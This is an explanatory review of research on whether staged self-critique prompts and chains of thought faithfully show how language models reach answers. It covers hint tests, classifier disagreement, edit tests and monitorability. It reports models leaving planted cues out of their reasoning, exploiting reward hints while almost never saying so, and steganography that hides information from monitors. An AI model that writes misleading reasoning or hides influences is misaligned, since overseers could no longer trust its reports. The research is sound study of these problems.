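# Prompted self-critique in language models: does it make their reasoning transparent?

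## What a staged prompt asks for, and what would make its text faithful

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's question. Some users write system prompts that make the model work through named stages before it answers, such as a first intuition, a logical analysis and a critique of its own work. People who write these *staged prompts* usually want a better answer and an account of how the model reached it. That account is harder to check, because the model generates the stages in the same way as all its other text and could write a convincing account whatever had actually determined the answer.

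A *chain of thought* is any reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A staged prompt produces a chain of thought under headings the user picked. Most of the relevant research is about chains of thought in general, so applying it to staged prompts takes some care.

### The bat and the ball

A short staged prompt might run:

> Write three sections. Under "Intuition", give your first reaction. Under "Logic", work the problem out step by step. Under "Self-critique", look for mistakes in what you have written so far. Then give your final answer.

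A good puzzle to try it on comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that psychologists trace to Frederick (2005). A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars in total, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents. It is wrong, because the bat would then cost 1.10 and the pair 1.20. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) gives the algebra: x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 0.05. A model with the staged prompt above might write something like this (an invented example):

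| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Intuition | The ball costs 10 cents. |
| Logic | Let the ball cost x. The bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. |
| Self-critique | My first reaction just took 1.00 away from 1.10. With the ball at 0.05 the bat costs 1.05, which gives the right total and the right difference. |
| Answer | 5 cents |

The model may never have favoured 10 cents, even though this reads like somebody catching their own mistake. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) point out in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* that the original puzzle and its solution were probably in most models' training data. Discussions of the puzzle tend to bring up 10 cents as the tempting error, so a model is very likely to write "10 cents" after the heading "Intuition", even if it would have written "5 cents" straight away when asked for the bare answer.

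Some prompts all but tell the model to begin with a flawed answer. *Critical Thinking (DeepThink)*, a template in an online prompt library, has a first stage called "System 1 - Intuition" for the conventional answer that "a standard AI would give". The template describes this answer as "likely biased, incomplete, or generic", and a later stage attacks or audits it. The first answer is therefore written to give the later stage something to criticise.

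Some systems do fall into the trap without being told to, though. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a small predictor scores candidate lines of reasoning and the search follows the ones that score well. The line "subtract 1.00 from 1.10" reads smoothly, so it can get a high score, and the search may then commit to it without exploring the algebra. A reader who sees only the words "10 cents" cannot tell this case from the staged one.

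### Two routes to an answer

Models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In Hagendorff and colleagues' account, the model passes the text so far through its layers once and produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Every later step can therefore use what the model has already written. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) adds that each token gets the same amount of computation. A model that has to answer immediately gets a fixed amount however hard the question is, but it can get more by writing something first.

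The token "10" under the heading "Intuition" takes as much computation as any token under "Logic", so it doesn't come from a quicker or more instinctive process. When the model generates it, it has access to the whole prompt, including the instruction that a self-critique will follow. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues strongly that step-by-step text comes from the same generator as the answer, so there is no separate deliberate system to check the intuitive one. It acknowledges that the written steps are useful because they store intermediate results that the model can use.

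The answer can draw on the question in two ways:

```
question  ──►  written stages  ──►  answer
question  ────────────────────────►  answer
```

The model can derive its answer from the stages it writes, or directly from the question without using the stages. It can also do both at once, because the final token depends on all the text before it, including the question and the stages.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new bat-and-ball-style puzzles, so that models could not just recall the answers, and gave them to successive OpenAI models. GPT-3-davinci-003 got 5% right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80%. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out its reasoning every time. Correct answers rose to 28% and tempting wrong answers fell to 29%, but other errors rose from 15% to 43% because much of the algebra was bad. For this model, the written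 steps clearly changed the answers. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its share of correct answers fell from 95% to 88%. It could solve most of these puzzles without writing anything down, so any reasoning it did write for them was largely optional.

In a follow-up reported in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the "more than" phrase from the bat-and-ball puzzles. The same GPT-3 model then answered all of them correctly, so the phrase had been leading it to the wrong subtraction. If this model had written "10 cents" under "Intuition", that would have fairly reported the answer it was leaning towards. The same words would be much more suspect from GPT-4, which gave no trap answers on these puzzles when left to answer freely.

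These are old models, and newer ones can do more without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the set of tasks the model can do with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded" (cited in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested only hard problems, because on easy ones the text may be a rationalisation after the fact. The bat-and-ball problem is very easy for a current model.

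Developers train *reasoning models*, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before the visible answer. This *reasoning trace* goes into a separate channel, and users may get only a summary of it. Emmons and colleagues could score only models whose internal traces they could obtain. Davies and Bearman want developers to open raw traces to qualified outsiders, but they accept that there are reasons not to publish them, because competitors could train on the traces and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

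Reasoning models have struggled to reshape their traces on demand, so if a user gives one a staged prompt, the stages will usually appear in the visible response, after the trace and before the final answer. The model therefore writes "Intuition: 10 cents" after a trace that may already contain the algebra and the correct result, so that line isn't a first reaction.

### Faithful, complete, legible

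Reasoning text is *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. It is *complete* if it mentions every factor that materially influenced the answer, and *legible* if a reader can follow it easily. People run these together all the time, and the puzzle shows why they shouldn't:

| What the model did | What the stages contain | Faithful | Complete | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
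| Recalled "5 cents" from training | The algebra, neatly set out | No | No | Yes |
| Worked through the algebra, but also steered away from 10 cents because the puzzle was familiar | Only the algebra | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recalled "5 cents"; the algebra had little effect | Both factors, with the algebra as the deciding one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worked through the algebra | The algebra, in shorthand that few readers could decode | Yes | Yes | No |

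*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness to the model's real reasoning, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Legibility, meaning whether a human can follow the text, is closely related to plausibility and easy for models to achieve. Emmons and colleagues had a model grade the legibility of reasoning text from 0 to 4, and five reasoning models all scored above 97% of the maximum on hard problems. They distinguish legibility from faithfulness, which they think nobody can measure directly because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

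How much to pack into "faithful" is disputed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a demanding standard with four parts:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters, so that negating it would disturb the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion really follows from the written reasoning and not from some ulterior factor.
- *Completeness*: the text discloses all the critical causes.
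- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the relevant norms, such as logic.

Soundness, the last of the four conditions, is an awkward requirement for faithfulness. A model that really did subtract 1.00 from 1.10, and said so, would be faithfully reporting bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness is not strictly required, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

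The real disagreement is about completeness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in ordinary language is a compression and can't reasonably be expected to list every influence, so text that leaves a factor out may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues don't ask for every internal computation either, only for the causally important ones, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Still, it seems better to distinguish incomplete text from unfaithful text, because a reader who gets half the truth from the stages is in a different position from one who gets a false account, and a test that only looks for omissions can't tell these cases apart.

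Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the two routes into formulas. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. They set three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has read C has little left to guess about A.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once C is known, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer.
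- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C, so that altering C alters A.

The invented reply above easily passes the first test because its "Logic" stage ends in 0.05. It then passes the second automatically. I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C), so if C leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can't add any information about it. In that case the first condition implies the second, although Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent. Almost any staged reply that states its result before the answer line will meet both, whatever happened inside the model.

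This formal completeness is also weaker than completeness in the everyday sense. Suppose a stray note in the prompt had suggested 15 cents, and the "Logic" stage produced a bogus derivation of 15 cents without mentioning the note. The text would satisfy the formula but mislead the reader. Judging faithfulness therefore depends mostly on necessity, which, as Jia and colleagues note, can't be determined from a transcript alone. Testing it requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the answer.

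Davies and Bearman list three kinds of unfaithful text. In the first, the answer is already fixed and the text is written to justify it. In the second, the model needs the extra computation that writing provides, but the words don't describe that computation. In the third, called steganography, the text carries information in its word choice or ordering that an ordinary reader can't see. All three can look perfectly good. A cruder failure is sometimes visible, as when the model gets x = 0.50 in the "Logic" stage but still writes "5 cents" on the answer line. Barez and colleagues describe this pattern with a triangle whose hypotenuse is 16 in one step and 13 in a later one. The final answer there must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

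### Where staged prompts come from, and what people claim for them

Staged prompts draw on three earlier ideas. The first is chain-of-thought prompting (Wei and colleagues, 2022), which asks a model to write down its reasoning steps. The second is Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), in which a model gives feedback on its own output and then revises it; *ReFlect* (2026) still uses Self-Refine as a baseline. The third is the distinction between intuitive "System 1" and deliberate "System 2" thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in 2011. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) recounts how researchers used plain prompts to stand in for System 1 and chain-of-thought prompts for System 2. It also notes that researchers in this area often assume System 1 gets the answer wrong. Many staged prompts have kept that assumption.

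Several research systems use separate components for fast and slow thinking. *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (2024) has smaller models propose the intuitive thoughts. *PRIME* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has a "Quick Thinking Agent" answer first and a "Reflection Agent" assess that answer, then uses a slower pipeline only if the assessment finds problems. In a system like this, the first answer at least exists before anything criticises it. With a staged prompt, one model produces both the intuition and the critique in a single run, with instructions for both from the start. *PRIME* also looks up documents in its slow stage, so its better scores on medical questions are weak evidence that the stages themselves help.

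*Thinking LLMs* tested something closer to an ordinary staged prompt. One of its prompts instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to draft a response and evaluate the draft before writing the final response. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses, the win rate fell from 24.9% to 16.4%. The approach overtook a direct-answer model with equivalent training, by 52.5% to 48.4%, only after further training on which thoughts led to better responses. This result comes from one small model from 2024, but it suggests that adding the stages doesn't by itself improve answers.

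Users tend to be more optimistic. *Thought Simulation*, a forum post, reports that a two-step prompt "nearly doubles" a model's success rate from about 35%. The test had 17 tasks, so the gain is five or six tasks. onestardao, in *WFGY 2.0 Core Flagship*, offers a "reasoning OS" that makes a model plan, mark uncertainty and keep a small reasoning log, for "less hallucination and more stable answers". TAAFT's *The TriMind Analyzer* promises transparency. Its first stage is to give "a transparent, step-by-step explanation" of how a character called the Architect reasoned, and two more characters then criticise and merge. Researchers make similar claims. Tran and colleagues state that their format of sub-questions and sub-answers "enhances transparency and verifiability", but their accuracy scores don't test that claim.

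Maharshi's blog post *Contemplative LLMs* describes a prompt that went viral. It requires at least 10,000 characters of "contemplation" and supplies sample phrases such as "Wait, that doesn't seem right..." Maharshi modelled the prompt on published reasoning from o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and acknowledges that it only mimics the thinking process. He hopes that an expression of doubt will steer the tokens after it towards a better path. That hope is reasonable, but it concerns accuracy rather than transparency. When the prompt has supplied the doubtful phrases, their appearance in the output shows that the model followed the instruction, but is little evidence of whether it was uncertain.

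Researchers as well as hobbyists treat such text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify how each one used it. In 21.7% of the papers, and 40% of the 35 medical ones, a central claim depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation. These figures are rough because a model classified the papers from excerpts.

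### Three claims to test

"The stages show how the model reached its answer" bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. *The answer depends on the stages.* If someone changes x = 0.05 to x = 0.07 in the "Logic" stage and lets the model carry on, the answer should move to 7 cents, or the model should notice the error and correct it openly. If it calmly writes "5 cents", the stage wasn't doing much.

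2. *The stages name what influenced the answer.* If familiarity with the puzzle settled it, or a remark elsewhere in the prompt did, the text should mention that.

3. *The critique really checks.* It should reject a wrong answer and pass a right one, because of what is wrong or right about them.

Either claim can hold without the other. A model may need the extra tokens to compute but fill them with words that describe something else, in which case only the first claim holds. A model might also write "this is a well-known puzzle and the answer is 5 cents", which would be a true report even if deleting it changed nothing. Barez and colleagues would not call that report faithful, since it fails their test of causal relevance, but it would still help a user who wants to know where the answer came from. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a condition similar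 to the second claim, under which a chain of thought would count as a model interpreting itself if its elements accurately reflected elements of the internal reasoning.

The puzzle offers an unusually simple check for the third claim, which is to add the two prices and compare the total with 1.10. The "Self-critique" in the invented reply does this correctly, rejecting 10 cents and approving 5 cents, but a retelling of the famous puzzle would do the same without any real checking. It would be more informative to see what the critique does after a "Logic" stage that confidently concludes 10 cents. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that an exact check on each step can't come from more output of the same generator, which is a reason for pessimism. But an inexact check could still be useful. Adding two prices is easier than solving for one of them, so a model could get the solution wrong and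 still catch the mistake. Researchers have to count how often critiques actually catch such mistakes.

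## Tests that plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it

On an ordinary question, researchers don't know what influenced the model's answer, so they can't check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In a *hint test*, they add a known influence, a cue that points to a particular answer. They then select the cases where the cue changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning text mentions the cue.

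### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Baseline answer.* The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without any hint. Suppose the model picks C.
2. *Planted cue.* The researcher asks again, adding for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The hinted option is a wrong one, picked at random.
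3. *Changed answer.* The case counts only if the model now picks B. If it stays with C or moves to D, the researcher drops the case.
4. *Judgement.* A classifier, which can be a keyword search or another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a mention rate: of all the answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint.

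Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer credited to an authority. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their reasoning never mentioned the feature. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the reasoning stays roughly the same while the answer changes with the bias, the question must be influencing the answer directly, not only through the written reasoning. The finding is limited, however, because the written steps could still contribute to the answer.

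Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, which covers a broad range of exam subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, training led models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

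### Mention rates by model and by hint

Young used the same six categories of hint, though with more explicit wording:

- *Professor*: a Stanford expert believes the answer is B.
- *Earlier answer*: the model supposedly chose B in a previous conversation.
- *Metadata*: tags in the question list B as the answer key.
- *Grader*: a note explains that the automated grader expects B.
- *Stolen key*: somebody got into the answer database without permission and found B.
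- *Position*: the researcher reorders the options so that the target comes first, and adds no text.

Averaged over the hint types, the hints changed as few as 20.2% of a model's answers (MiniMax-M2.5) and as many as 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B). The five hints with text changed 10,276 answers. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

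| Model | Professor | Earlier answer | Metadata | Grader | Stolen key | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 67.1 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6 | 16.7 | 85.0 | 96.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.4 | 42.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 48.0 | 13.9 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.1 | 31.0 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
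| MiniMax-M2.5 | 68.2 | 34.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 51.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.2 | 55.6 | 88.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.5 | 29.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.4 | 58.1 | 74.8 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.9 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 53.2 | 32.5 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
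| All models | 53.9 | 35.5 | 69.9 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 69.7 |
| *Number of switches* | 2,034 | 650 | 1,531 | 2,829 | 3,232 | 10,276 |

The kind of hint matters about as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader note in 96.4% of cases and the professor in 24.2%. The last column also depends on which hints changed each model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale leads Qwen3.5-27B by 21.6 points in that column, but by only 5.1 points (74.6% against 69.5%) if every hint type counts equally. A score such as "90% faithful" therefore partly reflects the choice of hints. Young found no strong linear relationship between the mention rate and the number of parameters a model uses per token.

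Young suggests that models mention rule-breaking hints more often because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems, whereas admitting deference to an expert or to an earlier answer conflicts with training for independent reasoning. This is a guess, and chance may explain part of the low mention rate for earlier-answer hints. A model that wavers between two options might switch after almost any change to the prompt, so the hint itself would have had no influence to mention. The position hint, which adds no text, produced 186 switches in nearly 6,000 runs, or about 3%. The earlier-answer hint produced 650, or about 11%. If about 3% of runs would have switched anyway, they would account for roughly a quarter of the 650.

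The professor and earlier-answer columns are probably the most relevant to somebody using a staged prompt. Prompts often include the user's opinion, an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answers, but they rarely include a stolen answer key. Models may acknowledge helpful cues even less often than these, and most of what an ordinary user puts in a prompt is there to help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

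The type of model also affects monitorability, which is how well an observer can follow what drives a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On a professor cue, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% for monitorability, against 43.9% for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. An ordinary model with a staged prompt is closer to Qwen 2.5 72B, so the rates in the table may overstate how often it would mention a hint. They may also overstate this for the visible stages of a reasoning model, because Young's judge read the reasoning traces, and visible answers mention hints less often.

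The same work looks at cases that the usual hint test excludes, where the model keeps its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67% to 76% of the total, and many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either. That is less clearly a problem, because a complete account doesn't have to include the professor's opinion if it made no difference to the answer.

### What counts as a mention

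Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same model. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the classifiers applied different criteria.

A companion paper isolates the effect of the classifier. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases:

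- A *keyword search* with 38 patterns, such as "professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
- A *pipeline* gave 82.6%. It accepts any text that the keyword search catches and passes the rest to a panel of three language models, which decide by majority vote.
- *Claude Sonnet 4*, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.90.

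Most of the disagreement comes from texts like one Young uses as an illustration. The text mentions that the professor suggested B, then gives an analysis of the chemistry that also arrives at B. The keyword search finds the mention of the professor and counts the hint as acknowledged. Sonnet classifies the analysis as independent and the mention as incidental, so it doesn't count the hint as a reason for the answer. For professor hints, the pipeline accepted 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected.

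A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, shows how little the two have in common here:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o = share of cases where the two classifiers agree      = 0.565
p_e = share where they would agree by chance              = 0.537
κ   = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537)                       ≈ 0.06
```

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. For grader hints it was 0.42, and the two overall rates differed by only 2.9 points. (Young's results for the keyword search alone don't quite add up: the rates by hint type imply about 82% overall, not 74.4%. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent, so the comparison between those two is safer.)

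Young considers both readings defensible. But the test only includes cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, which somewhat favors the stricter reading. If the model moved from C to B when the professor hint was added, a text that presents B as an independent conclusion is probably wrong about that, even if it mentions the professor. Its reader gets a useful warning about the hint but a false account of how the model reached its answer. The pipeline rate roughly measures how often readers get the warning, and the Sonnet rate roughly measures how often the text acknowledges that the model relied on the hint. A user who only wants to know what to be suspicious of can use the higher rate, but the lower one is a better measure of faithfulness. Neither has been checked against human judgements, so both could be off.

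### Whether leaving out the hint makes the text unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava defend incomplete explanations in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and think the hint test measures the wrong thing. They first reproduced the usual result by giving three small models (two from the Llama family and Google's gemma-3-4b) science and general-knowledge questions with a professor hint, a metadata hint or black squares marking an option. In the cases where a model switched its answer, its reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint about 80% of the time or more for every model, task and hint, and nearly always for metadata and black squares. Two larger models did a little better, with failure rates down to 65% in some settings.

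They then applied other measures to the texts that had failed the hint test. One retrains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Llama-3.2-3B passed this test on at least half of the texts that the method could assess, and on 32 of 34 in one setting. The equivalent figure for gemma-3-4b was 25 of 191. Replacing the whole text with dots also changed some of the answers. These results suggest that many of the texts contained reasoning that affected the model's answer.

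Another of their experiments separates the two routes from question to answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint, c_h the reasoning written with it, and p the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

```
direct effect   = average of  p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = average of  p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)
```

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint, but that doesn't mention it, and attach it to the question without the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence. This happened with the professor hint for all three small models on all three tasks. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, which makes sense because the tag contains the answer.

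In one of their examples, the model must say what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, it correctly answers "closed". When a hint in a metadata tag points to "open", the model reasons that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. Its reasoning never mentions the tag, but the tag seems to have changed the argument, which then leads to the new answer.

This is good evidence that the answer can depend on the written text, but much weaker evidence that the text includes what influenced the answer. The explanation in the circuit example also seems misleading rather than just incomplete. The stated reason for choosing "open" is that the path must be unobstructed, but the model apparently settled on that argument because of the tag. A longer explanation wouldn't help unless it mentioned the tag.

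The 80% figure is weakened by errors in the judge, a small language model. When Zaman and Srivastava compared it with their own reading of 100 texts, it had a precision of 36%, a recall of 31% and an accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that the judge flagged 14 texts and the researchers flagged 16, with only 5 in common. The overall rate is therefore about right, even though the judge often picked the wrong texts. The researchers repeated the unlearning and dots tests on texts that didn't contain even the words of the hint, and the results barely changed.

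### Asking more than once

If a text leaves out the hint merely because it is a compressed account, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure they call faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k replies mentions the hint:

```
faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here n is the number of sampled replies that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k replies come from the ones that don't mention it. Suppose 10 replies switched and 2 of them mention the professor:

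```
k = 1:  1 − C(8,1)/C(10,1) = 1 −  8/10   = 0.20
k = 5:  1 − C(8,5)/C(10,5) = 1 − 56/252  ≈ 0.78
```

The researchers sampled 128 replies per question. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b got close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, more samples hardly helped the small models. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, improved on all three hints, but most on the professor hint.

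Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that random mentions would make the curves grow in a similar way for every hint. That isn't quite right, because a very low rate of random mentions produces a curve that looks flat. If each reply had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. With a 0.5% chance per reply, it would be only about 0.08. The curves could differ simply because replies mention some kinds of hint more often than others, and we can't tell from the curves whether the replies that omit the hint were compressed or misleading.

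A user normally sees one reply, so the relevant figure is the one for k = 1. In the worked example, that user has a 20% chance of finding out about the professor, and the 78% applies only if they ask for more replies. Asking can be worthwhile, because if one reply in five cites the professor's opinion, the user has something specific to check. But this works worst for cues such as metadata, which users may not know are in the prompt, for example when they have pasted in a document or web page.

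### Hints that take work to use

A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" by copying the letter without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, tested harder cases in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could detect from the reasoning that a model was using the clue. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

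This fits the two routes. If the clue were a coded message that the model couldn't decode in a single step, the model would have to write out some of the decoding, and the clue would show up in the text. The low mention rates for simple hints therefore don't apply to influences that take several steps to use. This is encouraging for safety monitoring, where a major worry is complex harmful plans that a model would probably have to write down.

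People who use staged prompts have less reason to be encouraged, because a user's stated opinion, an expert's name or a puzzle the model partly remembers can sway an answer without any written reasoning. As newer models manage more without a chain of thought, fewer hints will require them to write out their reasoning.

### What a self-critique can find

In the circuit example, a critique stage could correct the error by pointing out that an open circuit carries no current and changing the answer back to "closed". The user would get the right answer but still not know that a tag in the prompt had caused the error. If the hint had led to a more plausible argument, the critique might find nothing wrong with it. In both cases, the critique can assess the written argument competently and still miss an influence that the model never wrote down.

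The hint is still in the prompt when the model writes the critique, so the critique could mention it. It could also be swayed by it. An obvious remedy is to ask for hints explicitly, and Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models with MMLU questions and misleading hints. The system prompts are close to what a staged prompt might contain:

| Addition to a basic step-by-step prompt | Replies that mentioned the hint |
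|---|---|
| None | 20.7% |
| A notice that researchers monitor the reasoning, with a request that it accurately reflect the model's reasoning process | 21.8% |
| An instruction to check for hints, report any and state whether the model will follow them | 100% |

These rates cover all replies, including those where the hint changed nothing, so they aren't comparable with Young's. The middle row is most relevant to people who write prompts asking for transparency. Asking for an accurate account made no statistically significant difference.

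Mehta also tried the third prompt on questions without any hint and counted a reported hint in 68.2% of 220 replies, so the 100% doesn't show that the prompt solves the problem. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", so a reply like "I notice no hints" would count as reporting one. This could inflate both the 100% and the 68.2%, and it's hard to know by how much.

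The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the misleading hints 23.7 points more often. Neither result depends on the keyword search. Drawing attention to a hint may have made the models give it more weight. A staged prompt with a "check for outside influences" section could therefore make the text more informative but the answer worse.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and in the first condition 99.4% of the replies said they had. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint when asked, whether or not it had affected the first answer. Similarly, a critique may accurately list the hints in a prompt without showing which of them changed the answer.

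To test whether a remark in the prompt influenced the answer, a user can delete it and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer changes consistently over a few repeats, the remark probably mattered, even if the critique never mentioned it. This only works for influences the user can think of and remove, which rules out anything in the model's training data, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle.

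## Tests that edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes

An *edit test* checks more directly than a hint test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researcher keeps the question fixed, edits the model's chain of thought, returns it as if the model had written it that way, and asks for the answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, mostly three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

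- *Truncation*: cut the text off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer.
- *Inserted mistake*: have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the original model carry on from there.
- *Filler*: replace the whole text with dots.
- *Paraphrase*: have a language model reword the text without seeing the question.

In one of their questions, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what share of everyone has at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The written reasoning clearly affected the answer in this case, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in it, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and settled on 4.67%.

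It mattered much less on other benchmarks. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that they changed it more often.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
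| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's final answers with and without the written reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two ARC benchmarks and a similar set of school science questions. On LogiQA, unusually, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without becoming more accurate.

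Filler didn't improve on answering immediately, and paraphrased text worked about as well as the original. So for this model, the benefit of a chain of thought didn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with, or from information hidden in the choice of words.

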